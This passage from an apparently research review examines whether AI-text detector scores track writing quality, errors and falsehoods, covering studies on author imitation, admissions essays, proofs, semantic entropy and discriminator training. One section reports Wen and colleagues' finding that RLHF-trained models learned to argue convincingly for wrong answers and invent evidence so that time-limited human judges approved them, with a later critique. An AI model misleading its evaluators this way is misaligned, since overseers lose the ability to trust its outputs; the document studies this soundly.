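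Comparing answers within one model version can also hide a real relationship between style and accuracy. If a new version is more accurate and writes less like earlier models, its style and accuracy changed together, but a comparison within versions will not show it. The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to find the bad answers of a model already in use needs a score that works among that model's own answers.

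## Whether detector scores track readers' judgements of quality

A detector could help a supervisor find bad writing if, among one model's texts, readers thought worst of those the detector scored as most machine-like. Testing this on a mixture of human and machine texts can mislead in the same way as mixing texts from two versions of a model.

### Pooling human and machine texts

Suppose readers rate 100 stories by people and 100 by a model on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A detector scores the same stories from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group.

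| | Human stories | Machine stories | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Average detector score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between score and rating | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |

Detector scores do not show which of the model's stories are better, so an editor could not use them to decide which to publish. The correlation of −0.67 between detector scores and readers' ratings arises because readers preferred the human stories, which makes it weaker evidence than it appears that machine-like writing is bad writing. If readers had preferred the machine stories by two points, the same detector would have had a correlation of +0.67.

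When score and rating are unrelated within each group, the pooled correlation between them equals the correlation of score with the text's origin (0.95 here) multiplied by the correlation of rating with origin (0.71). So a detector that gets better at distinguishing machine text from human text will show a larger pooled correlation with quality ratings without getting better at measuring quality.

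Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation among the machine texts alone, or by including each text's true origin in the analysis alongside the score. Both methods are difficult because a good detector gives nearly every machine text about the same high score, which leaves little variation to compare with the ratings. Researchers can also change one detectable feature of a text, leave the rest alone, and see whether the ratings change.

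### Imitations of famous authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran the most detailed experiment on this question. They hired 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content.

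For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. They left out the passages that the imitations were based on.

Readers then saw pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by a machine, without being told which was which. In one task, they chose the better-written excerpt. In another, they also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers were college graduates from an online panel.

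| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Machine excerpts that Pangram flagged | 97% | 3% |
| Trained readers chose the machine excerpt as better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained readers chose it as closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers chose it as better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers chose it as closer in style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these preferences as odds ratios. For writing quality, the ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87 among trained readers and from 1.82 to 5.42 among general readers. They describe the ratios for the trained readers and the prompted models as a six- to eight-fold preference for human excerpts, which overstates it. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. A reader who picks one excerpt rejects the other, so this is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio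 of 0.13 means that trained readers picked the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the machine one. (The percentages for the prompted models come from the odds ratios by this conversion, which also reproduces the percentages that the researchers give for the fine-tuned model.)

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether Pangram's score was related to readers' choices. When trained readers judged the prompted models, the odds of their choosing an excerpt for its style were 6.3 times as high at a score of 0 as at a score of 1. This seems to suggest that trained readers dislike whatever Pangram detects. General readers penalised high-scoring excerpts little or not at all, and they favoured them when judging writing quality.

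However, these slopes are almost the same as the overall preference between human and machine excerpts. The table gives both as natural logarithms of odds ratios.

| Readers and task | Machine excerpt compared with human excerpt | Pangram score of 1 compared with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, style | −1.83 | −1.85 |
| Trained, writing quality | −2.04 | −2.01 |
| General, style | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| General, writing quality | +0.60 | +0.60 |

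One would expect this if the analysis pooled human and machine excerpts. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and none of the human ones, so its score was almost a human-or-machine label. If so, the slopes only reflect that trained readers preferred the human excerpts and that general readers preferred the machine ones on writing quality. They don't show that trained readers thought less of the more detectable machine excerpts, and Pangram missed only four or five of the 150 prompted excerpts, too few to test this.

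After fine-tuning, the slopes became flat or positive. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removed the penalty for detectable text. But Pangram flagged about one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so there was hardly any detectable text left to penalise.

They also measured how much of the relationship between score and preference went through clichés. Among trained readers, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of it before fine-tuning and a statistically insignificant 1.3% afterwards. If the score was acting as a label, clichés account for about a sixth of the trained readers' preference for human writing before fine-tuning. Two other measures of style raised the total to 25.4%, so most of what these readers disliked was either something other than style or aspects of style that the three measures missed. The 1.3% is hard to interpret because so little of the detection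 effect remained after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o's text much harder to detect and more popular with readers, but it also taught the model the imitated author's vocabulary, rhythm and subjects. Any of these could have pleased readers, whether or not it also made the text harder for Pangram to detect. For six of the 30 authors, detection almost disappeared after fine-tuning, but readers chose the machine excerpt for its writing no more often than before.

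The general readers' choices are clearer evidence that detectable text need not seem worse, since they preferred the prompted models' writing even though Pangram flagged nearly all of it. Their preference was slight, however, and their opinions were very mixed, with a kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The trained readers agreed more, at 0.41, but they were also the human writers, and may have been rewarding the kind of prose that their programmes teach.

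### Application essays

Isley and colleagues studied readers whose judgements had consequences. The master's programme in their study had banned AI writing, but GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025. The admissions office did not run a detector on the essays.

To measure quality, the researchers had a language model grade every essay on seven qualities, including grammar, voice and evidence of leadership. They weighted the grades to match five admissions officers' ratings of a sample of essays, and the resulting score correlated at 0.70 with those ratings. Average quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity, with a smaller gain in content.

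Applicants who submitted machine-written essays in 2023 and 2024 were less likely to be admitted, although better essays should improve an applicant's chances. The table shows the estimated change in the chance of admission for each essay that GPTZero flagged.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Change per flagged essay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −7.7 percentage points |
| About 400 details of the applicant and application | −1.5 points |
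| The same details and the quality of the essays | −2.6 points |

Four fifths of the raw gap disappeared once Isley and colleagues compared similar applicants, so most of it came from differences between applicants rather than between essays. This is the same pooling problem as with the stories. The penalty grew when they also adjusted for quality, because machine-written essays were better on average, which had hidden part of the penalty. On these estimates, better writing offset about 1.1 of the 2.6 points. A typical applicant who used AI submitted 2.3 flagged essays, which makes the total penalty about 3.5 points, or 6 points for essays of equal quality.

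These estimates come from ordinary admissions records, not an experiment. Applicants who have a model write their essays may also care less about the programme, in ways that even 400 measures do not capture. Adjusting for essay quality can also introduce bias, because using AI changes the quality. The estimates for 2023 alone were similar in size to those for 2024 but were not statistically significant.

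### The writing or its suspected origin

Readers can mark down a text because of how it is written or because they think a machine wrote it, so Isley and colleagues asked the five officers to rate both how good each sample essay was and how likely it was to be machine-written. The officers' ratings of machine authorship agreed with GPTZero clearly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.70. The AUC could only measure agreement with GPTZero because nobody knew for certain who had written the essays.

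Quality ratings were about 0.12 points lower for each step up the six-point scale of suspicion, after adjusting for the automated quality score and GPTZero's verdict. This amounts to 0.6 points between "very likely human" and "very likely AI". GPTZero's verdict had no clear effect on the ratings (an estimated 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.22).

Isley and colleagues take this as further evidence that the officers penalised AI use itself. But the same officer gave both ratings, and may have suspected AI because the essay seemed hollow. The automated score leaves about half of the variation in the officers' ratings unexplained, so it could have missed that hollowness. Essays that officers thought very likely to be AI also got lower automated scores, even though the grading model had no access to the officers' suspicions, so at least part of the difference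 seems to lie in the writing.

So the essays that the officers suspected were machine-written were worse than average, while those that GPTZero flagged were better than average. Perhaps the officers noticed mainly the poor machine essays and took the good ones for the work of strong applicants. If so, a reader's feeling that a text "sounds like AI" may be a better guide than a detector's score to how good the text seems, but a worse guide to whether a machine wrote it.

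An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the same essay to two groups of readers and telling only one group that a model wrote it. Isley and colleagues cite work by Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) on such a "disclosure penalty" for creative writing. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues only partly avoids the problem, because although readers were not told which excerpts came from a model, the trained readers may have guessed and judged those excerpts more harshly for it.

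### Better-rated models and easier detection

Better models are not necessarily harder to detect. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained two detectors to find the machine-written passages in texts that people and models had written together. They compared the detectors' results for 23 models with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

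The models that users rated higher were slightly easier to detect. A model with a lead of 100 Arena points wins about 64% of votes against the lower-rated one. That lead was associated with an F1 score 0.08 higher for one detector and 0.10 higher for the other. F1 combines the share of flagged passages that are machine-written with the share of machine-written passages that are flagged, and it is 1 for perfect detection. The smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.052), but the larger one is unlikely to be (p = 0.005).

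Tolstykh and colleagues suggest that more polished text has a more distinctive style. They also offer a simpler explanation, that highly rated models such as GPT-4o supplied far more of the detectors' training data than the small, older ones. The comparison also treats each model as a single point, so it can't show whether one model's better answers are easier to detect. For individual texts, the best evidence so far is the near-zero correlation that Garcés Arias and colleagues found across sampling rules.

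### The flaws that readers name

Votes and ratings don't show what readers object to. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people with experience in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", a popular word for poor text that seems to come from AI. They sorted the answers into seven kinds of flaw: irrelevance, low density of information, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some written by people and some by models, and five models' short answers to search queries. The copy-editors decided whether each text was slop, then marked the flawed passages.

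Across the collection, irrelevance, low density and tone were the strongest predictors of the overall label, but which flaws predicted the label depended on the purpose of the text. In news articles, the label was associated with problems of relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias. In the short answers, it was associated mainly with factual errors and poor structure.

A detector that uses only wording can pick up some of these flaws much more easily than others. A formulaic structure or a particular tone affects the wording throughout a text. But a detector would need the reader's request to find an irrelevant passage, and the facts to find a factual error.

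Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the labels from measurable features of the text, but did not compare the labels with a detector's scores. The most successful features described sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses were nested and how often the passive appeared. Simple classifiers using only these features reached AUCs of 0.64 and 0.68, so the features are only weakly related to what editors call slop.

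No classifier could have done very well on this task, because the editors hardly agreed on the labels. Kappa between pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, about what guessing would give. They agreed better about where the problems were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked in the articles overlapped with passages the other marked, although some overlap would occur by chance. It may be more realistic to test whether detector scores track particular flaws than whether they track overall quality.

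### Dense and defensive prose

Some measurable differences may make machine text harder to read. In October 2026, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, investigated a common complaint that AI writing had recently become more difficult. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine leading or nearly leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and from smaller open ones. They then counted features that earlier experiments had linked to difficulty in reading:

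- nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it"
- verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "this asymmetry bites"
- three or more nouns in a row, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- clauses that leave out an optional "that"
- long distances between words that depend on each other
- pairs of words that never occur in a large collection of human text.

All nine models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally need a living one. Most also put related words farther apart and used more strings of nouns. To check whether the content required this style, the researchers machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. In most of the newer models' chats and coding sessions, the features became less common after translation, so there was a plainer way to say roughly the same thing. Machine translation tends to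 replace unusual wording with common wording in any text, which could exaggerate the effect. But the older Llama models' text changed much less, so translation alone doesn't explain it.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald suspect that the style comes from rewarding models for correct answers while encouraging them to be brief. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for length. When nothing limited how far training could change the model, it dropped the optional "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people vary it with the context. It also began to drop "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, but it rarely began to shorten sentences in unrelated ways. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce part of the dense style, but it doesn't show that this happened in the leading models.

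If the complaint is right, this difference matters to readers and software can count it. But Clark, Martin and Mahowald did not test any readers. They inferred the difficulty from earlier experiments, many on single sentences, and a reader used to the style might cope well. The style also varies among advanced models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of the difficult features.

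Dense prose could also mislead detectors that rely on predictability, such as Binoculars. Rare word pairs make a text less predictable, so a model's prose could become harder to read and also score as more human. However, the measurements of predictability used simple counts of short word sequences, and the same prose might be quite predictable to a large reference model trained on similar prose.

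Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, did test readers, but only four. They had GPT-6 Astra revise paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT, each once with a prompt only to polish it and once with a prompt to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The second prompt led to many more qualifications, such as statements that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion.

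The readers, all doctoral students in computer science, saw 20 paragraphs, each in only one version. On a seven-point scale, their average rating for ease of reading was 5.75 for the polished versions and 5.05 for the defensive ones. Their rating of the effort required rose from 2.55 to 3.60. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra effort caused no misunderstanding that the questions could detect.

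One model wrote both versions of each paragraph, so a difference between human and machine authors cannot explain the result. Ease of reading is not the same as quality, however, because some of the sentences that made the paragraphs harder to read also made them more accurate. Liao and colleagues had two other students check 60 of the qualifications added by GPT-6 Astra and two other models against the full papers. Both students judged 36 of them redundant and 16 warranted. When GPT-6 Astra withdrew a claim altogether, the paper's authors had usually overstated it or offered it as an explanation without testing it.

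### Watermarks

Watermarking comes closest to changing detectability alone. The same model answers the same kinds of request with and without a hidden pattern in its choice of words, so differences in authorship, subject or post-training do not confuse the comparison. In the tests described earlier, neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic found that its watermark made answers worse, yet someone with the key can identify a long watermarked answer with great confidence. A high watermark score is therefore evidence of a text's origin but is almost useless for judging its quality.

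Ratings of single answers could still miss a loss of variety between answers. Anthropic's key replaces fresh random choices, so two answers that begin the same way might stay more alike than they otherwise would, and a user who saw only one would not notice.

Even a watermark's score could correlate with quality across a varied set of answers. Since the watermark is weaker where only one wording is right, factual answers would tend to score lower than stories. If readers also rated factual answers higher, low watermark scores would go with high ratings. Someone who didn't separate the two kinds of answer might conclude that the watermark was damaging the writing.

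## Whether detector scores track errors and falsehoods

A detector's score is evidence about who wrote a text. Whether the text is true and whether it was meant to mislead are separate questions. Suppose three people publish summaries of a court ruling, all written by a model. A journalist publishes an accurate summary, a careless user publishes a false one without checking it, and a propagandist knowingly publishes the same false one, word for word. No detector could tell the careless user's intentions from the propagandist's using the text alone, because the two texts are identical.

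Detectors learn from texts labelled "human" or "machine". If the same model writes both true and false sentences, they are all labelled "machine", so training doesn't teach the detector to tell them apart. A detector might learn to use errors as a clue if they were more common in machine texts than in human ones. But a wrong date changes only one or two tokens, while habits of style affect the whole text, so style is usually a much easier clue to use.

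### True and false sentences from one model

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether detector scores track falsehoods using Grover, a language model for news that came with its own detector. They gave the model CNN articles with a question about each, and took the first sentence it wrote in reply. Annotators discarded the nonsensical answers (29%) and labelled the rest true or false. The researchers then built one set of articles containing true answers, as if a responsible user had checked them, and another containing false answers, as if an attacker had chosen them.

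After training on examples of both, Grover's detector distinguished true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the larger set. Some of that accuracy came from length, because a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. A simple classifier that used only the answer's length reached 56%. When the false answers had at most ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

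When Schuster and colleagues then replaced the true machine-written answers with true human-written ones, accuracy rose to 83%. The detector was evidently better at distinguishing a machine's false sentences from a person's true ones than from the same machine's true ones. The human answers were phrases copied from the articles, which may have made them easier to recognise. In another test, the detector was 95% accurate at recognising *New York Times* articles that ended with a single machine-written sentence.

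They also made false articles by altering human-written ones. A program deleted some uses of "not" and "no" from *New York Times* articles and inserted the same number where they were most plausible according to GPT-2. With two changes per article, the detector was 53% accurate, close to guessing. With ten changes, it reached only 65%. Human readers did better on the articles with two changes, but the researchers had highlighted the negations for them. The readers still missed 41% of the altered articles. In about 40% of the readers' errors, the added negation had not changed the meaning, so some of the "false" articles may not have been false.

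Looking things up helped much more than reading closely. On the question-answering articles, a volunteer with no outside sources had a macro-F1 score of 0.68, about the same as the detector's 0.71, while a volunteer who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. The volunteers' scores come from one person each and about 100 examples, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the two people.

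Schuster and colleagues conclude that language models write true and false statements in the same style, whereas people's style often changes when they lie. Their experiment supports this better for accidental errors than for propaganda, because the simulated attacker gave the model the same prompt as the responsible user and only kept different answers. A real propagandist would probably ask for something different, such as an alarming story about vaccines, and that request could affect the style. Accidental errors are often more relevant to someone supervising an assistant.

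### Readers who judged origin and truth separately

People can also judge whether a text is true better than they can judge who wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to rate news fragments on separate sliders for who wrote them and whether they were real or fake. The machine-written fragments came from seven models, the newest being GPT-4o.

| Machine-written fragments | Readers who judged the origin correctly | Readers who judged the truth correctly |
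|---|---|---|
| True | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| False | 58.6% | 75.1% |

Readers mistook most of the true machine-written fragments for human writing, but they correctly judged those fragments to be true about two thirds of the time. They could therefore assess the content to some extent without recognising that a machine had written it.

Readers were also more likely to recognise a machine's false fragments than its true ones. This could mean that the models wrote differently when producing fake news, or that readers took an implausible claim as a sign of a machine, which would produce the same gap even if the style never changed. Comparing true and false fragments by human writers would help separate these explanations, but the study seems to have collected very few judgements of human text.

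The scoring may also have overstated readers' accuracy on false fragments. A slider left exactly in the middle apparently counted as "fake", so a reader with no opinion would be marked correct on every false fragment and wrong on every true one.

Loth and colleagues report that participants' accuracy at judging whether a text was true fell from 71.2% in their first ten judgements to 60.9% in judgements 21 to 30, while their accuracy at judging whether a machine wrote it stayed near 56%. If this is right, tired readers get worse at noticing falsehoods but not at recognising machine text. The evidence is weak, though, because participants averaged fewer than five judgements, so the later figures come from a small and unusually persistent group.

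### Machine-written proofs

Mathematical proofs are a useful test because a proof is either valid or not, however well it reads. In October 2026, *SnapJudge* reported an experiment on proofs from research papers posted between 2019 and 2021. The researchers removed one proof from a paper, gave a model the rest of the paper, and asked it to write the missing proof in the same style. They repeated this with 15 models and collected about 47,000 pairs of human and machine proofs of the same results.

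They then trained detectors on these pairs and recommend one, also called SnapJudge, that examines a picture of the page, because extracting text from a PDF often garbles formulas. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 92% of the proofs by five leading models. At the same false positive rate on extracted text, Pangram 4 caught 66% after the researchers adjusted its threshold, and Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught about 0.1% each. SnapJudge had the advantage of training on proofs by the same models. A smaller version's detection rate on proofs fell from 88% to 81% when the researchers left one model at a time out of its training data.

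The formulas helped reveal the source. Detection fell sharply when the researchers deleted the mathematics or replaced it with placeholders. Writing a valid proof involves many choices, such as which steps to show and how to break up a long equation, and models may make these choices in characteristic ways.

To test whether the detectors were picking up mistakes, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each proof was correct in 1,100 of the pairs. The detectors flagged most of the correct machine proofs, at rates only a few percentage points below those for incorrect ones. They flagged none of the human proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol judged incorrect. However, at this threshold they flag only about one human proof in 1,000 anyway, so this last result rules out a large effect of errors on the score but not a small one.

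A detector that flags invalid proofs only a few percentage points more often than valid ones is almost useless for finding bad proofs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, 200 of them invalid, and a detector flags 96% of the invalid proofs and 93% of the valid ones. It flags 192 invalid proofs and 744 valid ones, so about 20.5% of the flagged proofs are invalid, compared with 20% of all the proofs.

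| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs | 192 | 8 |
| Valid proofs | 744 | 56 |
| Share invalid | 20.5% | 12.5% |

The flagged proofs contain errors at almost the same rate as the full set of proofs. The unflagged proofs are somewhat less likely to contain errors, but there are only 64 of them, and eight are invalid.

The researchers suggest that models fall back on stock phrasing when they don't know how to continue, which might explain the small gap, but they did not test this. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts could also be wrong, although the researchers checked separately that it could tell correct proofs from incorrect ones.

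A proof's validity has to be checked separately, because reversing one inequality sign can invalidate it without changing its style. Regardless of who wrote the proof, an expert can follow the argument, or someone can translate it into a formal language so that a program can verify every step.

### When approval rises but correctness does not

Checking is harder when time is short, and training a model to win the checker's approval could make it harder still. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which used rewards meant to imitate human judgements.

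For the main results, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The people judging answers could consult the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take roughly 15 minutes to read.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
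|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the second kind of reward, the judges' overall error rate on questions rose to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random. After training, the models argued more coherently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Nobody had asked them to do this, so a text can mislead people without any intention to deceive.

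The full test sets for the programming tasks, averaging 34 tests per problem, exposed wrong programs that had passed every test the students wrote. Simple measures of code also showed that the wrong programs became more complex and had fewer separate functions. But a probe, a classifier applied to a model's internal activations, did little better than chance at detecting the wrong outputs. The same kind of probe had an AUC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A machine-text detector would not have separated the right outputs from the wrong ones, because a model wrote both.

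Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so the model being trained had little chance of learning to be right and could earn more reward mainly by sounding right. When the shortened story lacked the necessary information, the model's activations may have contained no information about the correct answer, which could help explain why the probe failed.

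Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, the full stories and room for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. Even then, reward did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally, which suggests that the original pattern also depended on other details of the set-up.

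Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real supervisors often can't check a long document either. That is reasonable to study, but their paper presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF without mentioning these limits. The experiment is better evidence about training with a judge who cannot check the answer than about RLHF in general. The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has gaps, because they retested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the study with human judges. On the programming task, they found that about a third of the prompts had been cut short, but they did not retrain the model without this fault. They agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

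### Asking the same question several times

Some statistical signals do track errors. One of the best known is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, based on a simple idea. If a model has no reliable basis for an answer, it will often give a different one when asked again. The method has three steps:

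1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, with a fresh random choice at every token.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if another language model judges that each implies the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probability of each group and calculate the entropy, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can replace them. *HalluScan*, a benchmark discussed below, uses this simpler version. In the following invented example, all ten answers to each question are worded differently. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C.

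| Question | Meanings of the ten answers | Entropy if every wording counts separately | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, 10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| What does sotorasib target? | KRAS G12C, 6; KRAS G12D, 3; EGFR, 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon? | Yes, 10 | 2.30 | 0 |

If each wording counts as a separate answer, all three questions look equally uncertain. When answers are grouped by meaning, only the question about sotorasib gets a high score. The model's most common answer to that question is correct, so a high score means that an answer is unreliable, not necessarily false. The model's answer about the Great Wall is false every time, yet its score is as low as the score for Paris.

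Measuring semantic entropy requires access to the model and the question, because it involves asking the model to answer again. A supervisor usually has that access, but a machine-text detector usually has only the finished text.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. Its average AUC at separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The researchers counted every kind of error, including consistent ones that the method was not designed to catch, so the method may do better on the errors it targets. However, they withheld the passages that some questions referred to, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes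 to study.

For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy again did better than asking the model directly. But the method can fail to group answers that agree. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

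Its main weakness, as in the Great Wall example, is that it doesn't catch mistakes an LLM makes consistently, as Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024). A model may repeat a misconception from its training data, or make the same reasoning error every time.

### Semantic entropy in 2026

Researchers still use semantic entropy as a standard baseline. *HalluScan* (2026) includes it in a benchmark and describes agreement among answers as a sign of factual grounding. That claim is too strong, since agreement shows only that the model is consistent.

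In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested how many errors persist by asking two small open models factual questions in many wordings and with different sampling settings. Gal also worked on the original method. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one variation and 36% under none. The paper calls the persistent errors "confabulations", a word that Farquhar and colleagues used for inconsistent ones. When an added instruction invited the models to say "I don't know", the share of persistent errors without any sign of doubt fell from 36% to 4%.

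Semantic entropy can detect some persistent errors, because a model can give ten different wrong answers. It can also miss recoverable errors, because an error that disappears under one unusual wording can look perfectly consistent under the original one. This may partly explain why seven uncertainty-based detectors missed similar shares of persistent and recoverable errors, 34% and 36%. But when the models could say "I don't know" and still gave a confident wrong answer under every variation, the detectors missed 50%. Results varied greatly between detectors, and the seven included methods related to semantic entropy but not semantic entropy itself. Signals from the models' internal activations were the most useful for detecting persistent errors.

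*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), which examined nine open models with up to 72 billion parameters, supports the idea that many errors leave a trace in the probabilities. Between 16% and 47% of the wrong outputs, depending on the model, came after the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 20%. In these cases, sampling again would often reveal the disagreement. In the others, the correct answer would appear less often or not at all, although the wrong answers might still differ from one another.

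A first mistake can also make later ones harder to detect. Suppose a model wrongly writes that a chemist grew up in Vienna. If asked repeatedly where the chemist studied, with that sentence in its context, the model may keep answering "the University of Vienna". *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found this pattern in four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. There were almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones. The paper did not report the entropy of true claims alongside these figures, so the figures don't show how many of the later errors a detector would miss.

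Post-training might weaken the signal further, because it could turn a slight lean towards a wrong answer into a consistent error, just as it turns a slight preference for one phrasing into near certainty. However, the models in the original tests had already gone through post-training, and the method still worked on them.

None of these 2026 experiments measured semantic entropy on a leading model. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a review from November, reports that current models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and attributes this partly to tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Much of that evidence concerns the confidence models state in words, which can be high even when their answers vary. In Chakrabarti's results, the average semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run fell from 0.37 in the smallest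 model to 0.26 in the largest. If that trend continues in much larger models, and the entropy of their true claims does not fall as much, semantic entropy will be less useful for finding the errors that remain.

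## Discriminators and AI judges in training and evaluation

A general machine-text detector has little chance to learn about errors. A discriminator trained to distinguish a model's answers from an expert's answers to the same questions may do better, because it is given the question and the human answers are known to be good. Developers can use such a discriminator to train the model as well as to evaluate it.

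### Learning to pass for the expert

Adversarial imitation trains a model by rewarding it for answers that a discriminator mistakes for an expert's:

1. Collect expert answers to a set of prompts.
2. Have the model answer the same prompts.
3. Train the discriminator to tell the two sets of answers apart.
4. Use reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the discriminator attributes to the expert.
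5. Return to step 2, because the model now answers differently.

Write p for the probability that the expert gives a particular answer to a prompt and q for the probability that the model does. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, and D is the probability it gives to the expert, its average loss on that answer is proportional to −p log D − q log(1 − D). This is smallest when p/D = q/(1 − D), so the optimal discriminator is

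D = p/(p + q), and log[D/(1 − D)] = log(p/q).

One common choice of reward is this log-ratio. In the following invented example, an expert and a model answer a mathematics question.

| Answer | Expert | Model | Optimal D | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| Correct, with every step shown | 25% | 30% | 0.45 | −0.18 |
| Wrong | 5% | 40% | 0.11 | −2.08 |

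The log-ratio rewards resemblance to the expert, so it discourages wrong answers here only because the expert gives them less often than the model does. For the same reason, it slightly discourages the correct answer with every step shown. If the model's error rate fell to 1% while the expert's stayed at 5%, a wrong answer would have a log-ratio of +1.61, and the reward would push the model towards making more mistakes.

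Ordinary fine-tuning on expert answers also aims to make q equal to p, but it behaves differently from the log-ratio reward when the model can't match the expert completely. Fine-tuning penalises a model most for never giving an answer that the expert gives, while the log-ratio reward penalises it most for giving answers that the expert never would. Under the log-ratio reward, a model can therefore do well by repeating a few safe answers, even if they are less varied than the expert's.

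### Supervision without judging

Training a model to imitate an expert against a discriminator is attractive for oversight because nobody has to judge the model's answers. The expert only has to do the task well. When people compare answers instead, they have to notice what is wrong with them, and reinforcement learning can teach the model to exploit whatever they miss. If no discriminator could distinguish the model's pairs of prompts and answers from the expert's, the model's average quality would have to match the expert's.

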